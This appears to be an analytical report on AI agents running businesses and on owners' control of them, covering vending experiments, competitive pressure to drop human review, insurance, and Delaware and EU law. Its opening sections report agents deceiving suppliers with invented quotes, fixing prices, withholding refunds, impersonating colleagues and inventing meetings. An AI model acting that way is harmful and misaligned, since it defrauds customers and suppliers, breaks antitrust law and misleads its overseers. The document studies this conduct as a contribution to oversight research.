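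Opus 5 also behaved in ways that could get a real company sued. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It joined or proposed price agreements and broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed that the rivals split up products or set minimum prices.

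An owner who watched only the balance would have almost no chance of discovering that the business had stopped paying refunds. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT paid $655. The difference is about $108 a run, or 1% of Opus 5's average final balance. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' e-mails would save money with no clear penalty.

TechRepublic also writes that GPT "still won", which seems to conflict with Opus 5's higher average. Both can be true if GPT finished first more often but by smaller margins.

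A more capable model can behave better or worse than its predecessor. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, but that these tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. A company that had tested its agent with Opus 4.8 could therefore have found it behaving this way after a routine upgrade to Fable 5.

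The simulation leaves out nearly everything that restrains a real business. It has no regulator, no employees who might object, and no court where customers can sue if they don't get their money back. It also has no owner, and under its instructions the agent has full control and should expect no human input. The results therefore show what models do unsupervised, but not how hard it would be to supervise them.

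The models also identified their setting as a simulation. Andon Labs' co-founder responds, in *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, that a person playing a video game knows the game isn't real life, but that it is less clear that models reliably act on that difference. Mona's e-mails to real officials give this doubt some support.

### A plan to buy companies

The startup Skyfall AI says it plans to buy existing businesses and run them with an AI chief executive. This plan isn't evidence that an AI would do the job well. As the owner, Skyfall would by default decide which businesses to buy, how much money to put into them, and whether to replace the AI or sell the businesses. Calling the AI a chief executive wouldn't by itself determine whether it could sign contracts, borrow money or dismiss people without approval.

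Buying a business would allow a better test than opening a new one, because an established company has accounts from before the AI took over. If profits rose, outsiders would still need to know whether the old managers had stayed on and how often Skyfall's staff had overruled the AI, since good management by people could also explain the rise.

### How the owners intervened

| | What the agent decided | What people kept | Result | False or mistaken claims |
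|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Products, prices, discounts | Filling orders, restocking | Lost money | A meeting that never took place |
| Project Vend, phase two | Products and prices, with an AI chief executive approving discounts | Paying suppliers, choosing the chief executive | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Wrong revenue gap, business on four continents |
| Andon Market | Type of shop, stock, prices, whom to hire | Lease, employment contracts, final say on dismissal | $100,000 down to $60,000 in five months | Profit within three months, Luna as owner |
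| Vending-Bench 2 | Everything | Nothing during a run | $500 turned into $8,017 (Claude Opus 4.6) | No owner to report to |

In the real businesses, people kept the decisions that create legal obligations, such as paying a supplier or employing a clerk. At Andon Market, they let the agent make the strategic ones, including what kind of shop to open. Large companies, by contrast, have mostly used agents for routine work and left strategy to executives. Andon Labs could let an agent set strategy because a bad strategy would cost it a modest sum and still produce an interesting experiment. A company whose survival depends on its strategy would be risking much more.

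The people who caught the agents' mistakes generally knew something the agents hadn't told them. One employee knew who worked at Andon Labs, another knew about onion contracts, and Andon Labs knew that an employee kept arriving late. Seymour Cash had formal power over Claudius but no independent knowledge of this kind, and it approved most of what Claudius proposed.

Changing what an agent could do was more dependable than instructing it in conversation. Agents often stopped following such instructions after a while, so Claudius went back to offering discounts and Mona to impersonating colleagues. But Claudius couldn't pay a supplier without a person, however persuasive a customer was, and once its tools displayed the cost of each item, it was less likely to sell at a loss. An executive who corrects an agent should therefore check a few weeks later that the correction has lasted, or build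 it into the software.

This supervision took a lot of human attention for very little business. Y Combinator lists eight people at Andon Labs, and Anthropic's employees acted as unpaid inspectors because they enjoyed trying to trick Claudius. When the IEEE Spectrum reporter visited Andon Market, only two customers had come in during the previous hour, and neither had bought anything. The shop's owners still needed months to deal with one employee's lateness, so they would struggle to follow the appliance maker's 400 decisions a day.

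### Losing control to a bad agent or to a good one

Owners can lose control when an incompetent agent forgets its rules, invents meetings or gives away inventory, and the business does things nobody wanted. Nearly all the evidence from real businesses involves this kind of failure. Owners tend to notice these failures because the money runs out or an employee complains, and better tools reduced them between the two phases of Project Vend.

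Owners could also lose control because an agent does its job well. They might stop checking it, lose the ability to judge its decisions, or come to depend on it too much to remove it. The real businesses provide only hints of this. Anthropic noticed that employees tested Claudius less as they got used to having an AI-run shop in the office. Petersson told Fortune that the vending machine was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring". Executives could lose interest in a profitable purchasing department for the same reason, which would be riskier than losing interest in a snack machine.

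Nobody would lose much by switching off the agents in these experiments. Without Claudius, for example, Anthropic's employees would have to buy their snacks elsewhere. The experiments therefore can't show whether owners would remove an agent that earned most of their profit if they suspected it of cheating suppliers. Vending-Bench provides evidence of profitable misconduct but has no owner who might discover it. Neither the experiments nor Vending-Bench tests the case that matters most for large companies, in which an owner wants to overrule a profitable agent.

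A more capable agent could also be easier to control. It might remember the attendance policy, report its purchases accurately and recognise when it lacks authority. Vendo rejected a forged letter, an improvement on Claudius, which had accepted an employee's word about a vote. If progress mainly removes such weaknesses, owners will have less to correct, but also fewer visible mistakes to remind them to check.

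Andon Labs and Anthropic were looking for failures, so they probably found more of them than an ordinary owner would. They probably also corrected them sooner, which makes agent-run businesses look safer than they would be at a company that bought an agent to save time.

Publicity distorts the results too. Some people visited Andon Market because an AI ran it, which brought in sales that another shop couldn't expect. Andon Labs also has Pion to promote, an agent for running whole companies that it announced in September with a waiting list for customers. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. Failures also attract attention, so the coverage probably overrepresents the funniest mistakes.

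Where the model is known, the agents in the real businesses ran on versions of Claude from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released much stronger models. Errors such as the invented meeting may already be rarer. Petersson estimated in June that an AI could replace everyone at a vending machine company immediately, and at a company like Walmart in about two years. He recommended that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where it fails. That would measure an agent's competence without giving it authority. To learn about their own control, the owners would have to take the less comfortable step of removing a profitable agent from the real business for a week.

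## Why competition pushes firms to remove human checks, and when it does not

An owner who takes a profitable agent out of the business for a week gives up some of that week's profit, and a competitor may not do the same. Blind reviews and rehearsals also cost money that rivals can choose not to spend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on strict human oversight will probably fall well behind those that hand over substantial control, and may stop being competitive at all.

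They also argue that this pressure would grow. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors have reason to prefer businesses that need few people. Employers owe their staff minimum wages and social security contributions, but owe nothing comparable for software. Once companies expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it. Human review would then get worse and more expensive, because fewer people would know enough to do it.

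### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on review being slow or expensive, which it can be for routine decisions. Reviewing the appliance maker's 400 daily decisions properly takes five full-time people, which costs $400,000 a year at $80,000 each. For large decisions, the cost is small compared with what is at stake. If ten directors each spent three extra days on a $50 million acquisition, at $5,000 a day, their time would cost $150,000, or 0.3% of the price. Unless another bidder is about to buy the target, competition gives the board little reason to skip those days.

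The pressure also depends on rivals being free to drop human review. If a law or an industry-wide agreement requires every firm to keep it, no firm gains an advantage by dropping it.

Finally, competition pushes firms to drop review only when the resulting losses come late or fall on other people. A company that would quickly lose more than it saved has its own reasons to keep reviewing. Knight Capital, for example, had too few checks and lost money in the market within an hour.

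### Two firms and one decision

Suppose the appliance maker and a rival each decide whether to keep human review of their agents' decisions. Dropping review saves a firm $1 million a year, but it lets more mistakes through, which adds an expected loss. It also lets the firm quote prices and deliver faster, which takes business worth $2 million from a rival that still reviews. If both drop review, neither takes business from the other. The table shows one firm's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with both firms keeping review.

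| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 0 | −2 |
| Firm drops review, expected loss of 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Firm drops review, expected loss of 4 | −1 | −3 |

With an expected loss of 2, a firm does better by dropping review whatever its rival does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival keeps review, and loses 1 instead of 2 if the rival drops it. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop review and end up 1 worse off than if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With an expected loss of 4, dropping review leaves a firm worse off in either case, so both firms keep it.

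In this example, dropping review always leaves a firm 3 better off before counting the cost of mistakes, because the firm saves 1 and either wins 2 in business or avoids losing 2. Firms therefore drop review if they expect mistakes to cost them less than 3. If mistakes cost less than 1, both firms are more profitable without review, though people still lose the chance to refuse individual decisions. Competition makes the firms worse off only when mistakes cost between 1 and 3. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how often real companies are in that range.

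Executives may foresee the problem and still be unable to avoid it. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), competing firms automate more than is best for them as a group, even though every firm can see that automation reduces workers' income and therefore their spending. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* describes a similar trap for individuals who stop verifying what AI tells them, and argues that institutional norms can ease it by committing everyone to a higher standard. The logic carries over quite well to human review inside companies, though neither paper models it.

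### Who pays for the mistakes

Whether a firm drops human review depends on the loss it expects to bear, which can be much smaller than the total damage its mistakes cause.

| | Gain from dropping review | Cost to the firm | Drops review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all the damage at once | 3 | 4 | No |
| Customers bear half of it, without compensation | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| The damage appears after five years, and the firm discounts the future by 10% a year | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
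| An insurer pays all but 1, and charges the same with or without review | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| An insurer pays all but 1, and charges 2.5 more without review | 3 | 3.5 | No |
| Customers bear half, but none will switch to a firm without review | 1 | 2 | No |

Liability rules can preserve review by making the firm pay for damage that its customers would otherwise bear. They work less well for rare disasters. For example, an expected loss of 4 might come from a 1% chance of losing 400. A firm worth only 100 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is 1 and it drops review.

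### What insurers charge for

Insurance helps preserve human review only if firms that drop the review pay a higher premium or get less cover. Most cyber insurers don't seem to impose either penalty yet. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), they were mostly clarifying how existing policies apply to AI, and had few past claims to price the risk from. Without that history, an insurer would struggle to decide how much to discount the premium for having a human reviewer.

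Some insurers were discussing exclusions for cases in which an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision. Human review exists largely to catch such decisions. If insurers won't cover them, the company bears the whole loss and has more reason to keep its reviewers. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were already spreading through general liability policies and policies for professional mistakes by November, but that most clients hadn't checked their cover. A company that doesn't know about an exclusion won't keep reviewers because of it.

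Some evidence suggests that insurers care about human oversight. An IT Brew article on cyber insurers (2025) included a list of ten controls for reducing AI risk, with human oversight at the top. Snape's *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (2026) reports a warning from the broker Lockton that insurers could price autonomous transactions differently as human safeguards become less effective. Neither source gives premiums with and without human review, which would show whether insurance changes a firm's decision to keep human checks.

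Newer insurers may reward safeguards other than human review. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC, a startup that ties insurance for agents to audits and certification. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), another startup, Harbor, wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions before they take effect and insure the remaining risk. Phil Dawson of the specialist insurer Armilla told TPI Media Group that the whole intent of advanced AI is to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". An insurer with that view is unlikely to insist on a human reviewer.

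Automated monitoring could bring back the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a monitor costs 0.5 and cuts the expected loss from dropping review from 4 to 2. Dropping review now costs a firm 2.5, less than the 3 it gains, so both firms do it and each ends up 1.5 worse off. Without the monitor, both keep review and lose nothing. A monitor that cut the loss to 0.25 would leave both firms slightly better off than with review, but no person would check individual decisions.

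### What customers and suppliers require

Armilla's *Covering AI* reports that some large customers have started to require suppliers, by contract, to insure against risks such as biased or faulty AI systems, often for more than 10 million per claim. In a Geneva Association survey cited by Armilla, 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers signalled a need for dedicated cover for generative AI. Armilla sells such cover, so it has an interest in describing demand as strong.

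Contracts that require suppliers to carry insurance help with rare disasters, because an insurer can pay for damage that would bankrupt the supplier. But a supplier could buy the insurance without employing any human reviewers. There seems to be little evidence on how many customers would pay more, or wait longer, for decisions that a person had checked.

AI developers can require human review. Armilla's *Evolving Generative AI Usage Policies Create New Uncertainties for Insurers* describes an Anthropic policy under which a qualified professional had to review AI output before anyone used it in fields such as law, finance and employment. Such a rule stops companies that use the same developer's models from gaining an advantage over each other by dropping review, but a company can switch to another developer. The developer would also struggle to tell whether a professional had read the output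 or just pressed OK.

### Whether firms with less review do better

A good test would follow rival firms that differ mainly in how much human review they keep, and compare their profits, accidents and survival over several years. Such evidence appears to be missing. The available data come mostly from software development, where researchers can see that review is declining but not who gains from it.

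At the company that He and colleagues studied, human review fell behind as output per engineer nearly doubled. The study doesn't compare the company with its rivals, so it can't show whether less review won the company any customers. The gain in output took ten months and barely appeared in older parts of the code, even though the company gave its engineers AI tools without usage limits. A rival with mostly old software might have gained little by copying the company's approach.

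He and colleagues cite other companies where managers pushed staff to adopt AI. Shopify expected every employee to use it well, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. Executives can therefore create pressure to adopt AI themselves, before any customer leaves.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on the code-sharing site GitHub from early 2024 to mid-2026. People other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors who ran many agents, the share fell below 30%. Those contributors already had only about half of their changes reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole gap. These projects also don't compete for customers as companies do.

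Some companies deliberately drop human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." It also cites a study in which AI shifted developers' effort towards review without raising their productivity. That finding supports the assumption that review is expensive, but it doesn't show that StrongDM makes more money or has fewer failures than companies that kept their reviewers. In the VentureBeat survey, however, the share of organisations that let some changes go live without human review, or planned to, fell between July and August.

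### Owners can still sell their shares

A shareholder might object that no individual ever fully controlled a large company. A chief executive with 50,000 employees depends on people she never meets, and shareholders have never approved purchase orders. They can sell their shares or replace the management, and AI agents don't change that.

The objection is largely right about profit. If a company run by agents loses money, its share price falls and the board can look for a new chief executive or a different agent. Some owners are also better placed than managers to escape the prisoner's dilemma. A pension fund that owns shares in both firms in the example loses on both when they drop their reviews, so it has a reason to press both to keep the reviews.

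Kulveit and colleagues would reply that employees also influenced companies, because companies needed them, and that shareholders don't automatically gain this influence when agents replace employees. Their term for a future in which people stay wealthy, perhaps as owners of capital, while their role in economic decisions shrinks is "relative disempowerment". An owner who sees only healthy profits has no reason to sell shares, and selling them gives the company a new owner without changing how it runs.

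This reply is strongest if nearly every company makes the same change. As long as some rivals keep people in charge, investors can put money into them, and boards elsewhere can hire managers from them.

### Resistance that the argument leaves out

People may also resist before companies get that far. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual disempowerment scenarios model only feedback that makes AI spread further. They neglect, in his view, social processes that could slow or redirect the spread, such as organised opposition, differences between countries, and people's tendency to push back when they feel they are losing their freedom. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't.

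Jedlička writes about societies, but the same processes could affect companies. Organised opposition seems the most promising because it can bind competitors to the same rules. Jedlička cites the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. If such rules cover every studio, no studio can gain by dropping them. However, a strike works only while the studios need the writers. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, often had little lasting effect.

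Some countries would protect human review and others would not. Jedlička expects the European Union to moderate the effects of AI more than the United States does. An appliance maker that has to review its agents' purchases in Europe could still face competition from one that buys elsewhere. Resistance by individual employees is probably an even weaker protection. The clerk at Andon Market ignored some of Luna's requests, but that check disappears when a company has no clerks.

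Jedlička also lists path dependence, meaning that early choices limit later ones. This could favour Kulveit and colleagues' side of the argument, because a company that has lost its experienced reviewers has to pay to train new ones before it can restore review.

The paper's most useful point for companies may be that beliefs about AI can be self-fulfilling, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Suppose the first firm to drop review has to spend 1.5 reassuring wary customers, but a firm that follows doesn't. With an expected loss of 2, going first now leaves a firm 0.5 worse off, so neither wants to. But a firm that expects its rival to drop review does better by dropping it too, because it loses 1 instead of 2. Both firms could end up keeping review, or both dropping it, depending on what each expects of the other.

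Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 that the AI industry largely accepts that AI will take increasing control of governments and companies, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said people agree on this because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good, and he urged the audience to reject that view.

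Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance will succeed, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order.

### What AI company leaders said in November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of the companies that make these agents argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying of safety-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

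Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they talked about human control without substantially changing what they were building. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

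The dispute was mainly about society, and Amodei's distinction is hard to apply to a company. Choosing which country to enter is a task an agent could complete from start to finish, but for the company's employees it is also part of how the company is governed. The one specific check Amodei named was meaningful human supervision when AI helps build more advanced AI. An AI company that kept this check while a rival dropped it would be in the same position as the firm in the example that keeps review and loses 2.

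## What the law requires people to keep deciding

If the law requires every company to have people make certain decisions, no company can gain an advantage over its rivals by handing those decisions to AI. Company law already contains some requirements of this kind, although legislators wrote them with human managers in mind. They mostly set out who has the right to decide and how closely those people must supervise what others do for them. Very few require anyone to think a decision through personally.

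### What a Delaware board can hand over

More than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law requires a company's business to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, and section 141(b) requires directors to be human, so an AI agent can't be one. But the words "under the direction of" let directors leave nearly all the work to others. By statute, the board must still make a few decisions itself, such as whether to approve a merger agreement before shareholders vote on it.

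Delaware courts give boards wide latitude to delegate their authority but don't let them give it up. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a chief executive's contract let him leave with a very large payment if he judged in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. A shareholder argued that the directors had signed away their power to manage. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed, because the directors could still overrule him, even if that would be expensive.

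The same reasoning would probably cover the appliance maker's purchasing agents, which cost $4 million to replace after three years, because the directors can still dismiss them and pay that cost. A contract that forbade the board from overruling the agents would be much easier to challenge. So the law protects the board's formal authority and mostly lets the directors decide how much real authority to keep.

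### Relying on a machine's advice

Courts rarely second-guess a board's decisions. *AI In The C-Suite* explains that Delaware's business judgment rule presumes that directors acted in good faith for the company, which protects them from liability and encourages them to decide freely.

Directors can lose that protection if they don't inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board agreed to sell the whole company after a 20-minute talk by its chief executive, without reading the merger documents, and the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. The appliance maker's board also took 20 minutes over Brazil, but it had a written plan and was risking far less. Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness alone, and many have, so a careless approval is unlikely to cost a director money.

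Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on any other person whom they reasonably believe to be an expert and whom the company chose with reasonable care. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a person, so it doesn't obviously fit the last two categories. Sales figures it produces might count as company records. A simpler solution is for an officer to present the agent's analysis as her own report, which fits the statute's wording even if she understands the analysis no better than the directors do.

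Buying the agent from a supplier doesn't move these duties to the supplier. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) warns that the company and the directors and officers who oversee its systems are liable for getting such a purchase wrong, even though it looks like a routine software subscription.

### The duty of oversight

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which means setting up reporting systems and responding to warning signs. It comes from the *Caremark* case (1996), about a healthcare company whose staff had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The court set a very high bar for claimants, holding that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight shows the bad faith that liability requires (quoted in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box*). *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that claimants can prove this by showing that directors either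 made no attempt to set up a reporting system or consciously ignored the one they had.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a rare case in which such a claim survived an early attempt to dismiss it. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Food safety was central to Blue Bell's business because the company made only ice cream. The court found it reasonable to infer that the directors hadn't tried to oversee food safety.

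In the *McDonald's* case (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers also have this duty within their own areas. The claim was against the company's head of human resources, who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem.

The duty is much stricter about lawbreaking than about poor strategy. When shareholders sued Citigroup's directors for missing the signs of the subprime mortgage collapse, the court refused to treat a failure to foresee business risk as a failure of oversight. If an agent takes the appliance maker into Brazil and loses $20 million legally, the directors are unlikely to be liable under *Caremark*.

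Nobody yet knows how judges will apply the duty to AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) reported in May, in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, that no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. They also point out that opaque systems make internal monitoring harder because it is difficult to tell why a model behaved as it did.

### An illegal price and fourteen alerts

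Suppose the appliance maker is a Delaware company, and its US pricing agent agrees with two rivals' agents on minimum oven prices. Over six months, a compliance program sends fourteen alerts to the executive in charge of pricing, who reads them and does nothing. The scheme adds $12 million to profit. The company then pays $40 million in fines and damages.

The overcharged customers have to prove that the price agreement existed and cost them money, but not that any director knew about it. A shareholder who wants the directors to repay the company has to prove much more.

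She first needs documents. Since 2025, Delaware has generally limited shareholders' requests to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so she may not get the log of alerts at this stage. She then has to ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless because at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter impartially. A director might not be impartial, for example, if he or she would probably be liable. Finally, she has to prove that the directors acted in bad faith and that this caused the loss, so her chances depend on who knew what.

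| What the documents show | Claim against the directors | Claim against the executive |
|---|---|---|
| The alerts stopped with the executive, who read and ignored them | Weak | Strong |
| The board had no system for hearing about illegal pricing | Possible, if pricing law is central to the business | Strong |
| Directors saw two of the alerts and knowingly did nothing | Strong | Strong |
| Directors ordered a review, which missed the problem | Weak | Depends on what she told the reviewers |
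| A monitoring agent closed the alerts before anyone saw them | Weak | Weak |

A profit from the scheme wouldn't have helped the directors in the third row, because Delaware law doesn't let directors knowingly break the law to make money.

The last row is the most worrying for companies that use agents to monitor other agents. The company still pays $40 million, but no person has consciously ignored anything. As a company delegates more of its monitoring, fewer people may learn the facts that would make them liable. Directors are not fully protected, though, because a report that the monitoring agent keeps closing valid alerts is also a warning to them.

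AI can also make it easier to prove what an executive knew. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a case in which a chief executive used ChatGPT to plan a struggle over a subsidiary. The company gave several reasons for firing the subsidiary's key executives, but the court treated the chatbot sessions as evidence that the real motives were money and control. If the pricing executive had asked a chatbot whether she could ignore the alerts, the shareholder would want to use that conversation as evidence that she knew about them.

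### Independent judgement in Britain

Section 173 of the UK Companies Act 2006 states the duty to think more directly, requiring a director to exercise independent judgement. Directors can take advice, and the company can make contracts that restrict their later choices, but a director who always votes as an AI system recommends would risk breaching the duty. A breach would be hard to prove, because a director who independently agreed with every recommendation would have the same voting record.

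Barings bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses behind apparently excellent profits. Three senior managers, who hadn't understood how Leeson could be making so much money, later faced disqualification proceedings. The court held that directors may delegate but must still supervise, and must know enough about the business to do so. British directors who can't explain why their AI pricing agent is so profitable have reason to worry about that ruling.

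### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness doesn't prevent it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

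These rules come closer than company law to requiring actual control, because they cover knowing, refusing and reversing. But they apply mainly where AI could harm individuals' safety or rights. An agent that screens job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss would generally count as high-risk, but one that recommends Brazil, picks an acquisition or sets oven prices generally wouldn't. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover the decisions that boards mainly exist to make.

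Companies also have more time to prepare. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### When a chatbot gives the wrong answer

Outsiders who deal with a company's AI usually care less about who supervised it than about who will pay. A British Columbia tribunal gave a clear answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Another page on the airline's website correctly said that they couldn't. Air Canada refused the refund and, according to the tribunal, in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

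The tribunal rejected this. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one page over another. It awarded about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a company that could blame its software could escape most promises by automating them.

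Existing law is harder to apply to more complicated harms. An employer is normally liable when an employee wrongs somebody at work, and some scholars would extend that rule to AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* objects that the rule applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so a claimant may have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing or supervising it.

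### Delaware's plan for companies managed by AI

Delaware officials have drafted a law that would make something like Air Canada's separate entity possible. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, draft of 2 June 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AIC would have no board. Its sole owner, called the member, would be a person or a Delaware business and would appoint an AI agent as manager. The agent would run the company "without routine human supervision or intervention", in any lawful business except banking.

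AICs would exist only inside a 30-month "sandbox", a supervised trial with some rules relaxed. A committee including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice would decide whom to admit, and each test could last up to two years. AICs could test their services only on other organisations and would have to tell them that the state doesn't endorse the experiment. Criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply.

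The member would have good legal access to information, because the agent must document every action in a signed record and the member may read any record the company keeps. An electronic mark counts as a signature, so an agent could easily sign 400 records a day. The records would help establish what the agent did, but their accuracy would depend on the agent, and their explanations might too.

She would also decide the company's broad direction. She would write its statement of purpose, which limits what the company may do, and could change the agent's abilities and training.

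Her right to refuse a particular decision is less certain. The agent has to follow the company's operating agreement, but that agreement can't change the section that makes the agent the manager. The draft doesn't settle whether a clause requiring her approval for contracts above $100,000 would be a valid instruction or an invalid attempt to take management back.

It is firmer about stopping the agent. Applicants must swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate it, and must describe their emergency measures. The member can also dissolve the company at any time. If the company loses its agent, she must run the business herself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days in a row without one, a creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General can ask a court to dissolve the company, though the court may choose another remedy. Delaware requires people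 at the top of one other form of company, but this form would require an AI, so a member who decided that people should run the business permanently would probably have to move it into an ordinary company.

### When the member has to pay

The member must put in enough cash at the start and add more when necessary. The company's assets must exceed its debts, including possible ones, by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash. While it meets these and the other capital requirements, she is generally protected from its liabilities. The two main exceptions are when she uses the company for fraud or a "willful violation of law", and when she causes or allows it to do business that she knows or should know is outside its stated purpose.

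| What happened | Is the member protected? |
|---|---|
| The agent signs a contract that loses money | Yes |
| The same, but the company was short of capital at the time | Less clearly, and creditors can demand the missing capital |
| She set the company up to cheat suppliers | No |
| An agent that should sell ovens trades in currencies for months, and she reads nothing | Probably not |
| An agent that should sell ovens fixes their prices illegally, and she reads nothing | Unclear |

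The last row is unclear because selling ovens is within the company's purpose, so the second exception may not apply. The first covers a member who "used" the company to break the law, which doesn't fit a member who wasn't paying attention very well. The company itself would have few excuses, because the draft presumes that the company and its agent know anything the agent could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Those presumptions would help claimants with the problem the Institute for Law & AI describes, but the draft doesn't presume that the member knew anything.

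Where the "knew or should have known" standard applies, members benefit from watching the agent only if courts expect them to watch. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the agent strays outside its purpose, and that being held liable would cost the member $2 million. Reading the records properly costs $50,000 a year and lets her stop 80% of these episodes in time. She is certain to be held liable for the other 20%, because she saw the evidence. Watching therefore costs her an average of $90,000 a year, made up of $50,000 for reading the records and $40,000 in expected liability.

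If she reads nothing, her expected cost depends on how often courts decide that she should have known. If they decide that 20% of the time, it is $40,000 a year, and not watching is cheaper. At 80%, it is $160,000. Watching is cheaper when the rate is above 45%. If the law required actual knowledge, not watching would always be cheaper.

The draft gives courts reasons to rule either way on whether the member must review the agent's records. She can read all of them and owes the company duties of loyalty and care, which suggests that she should. But an AIC is meant to be run by an agent that works without routine supervision, and her lawyer would certainly argue this. Her duties are also hard to enforce, because she owes them to the company and only she may sue in its name. Enforcement would probably have to wait for a new owner or a court-appointed receiver.

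### Supporters and critics

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that prohibiting AI-run businesses won't work. They would rather give such businesses a legal identity, so that their actions can be traced and injured parties have someone to sue. Otherwise, they expect the activity to move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the admissions committee. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework.

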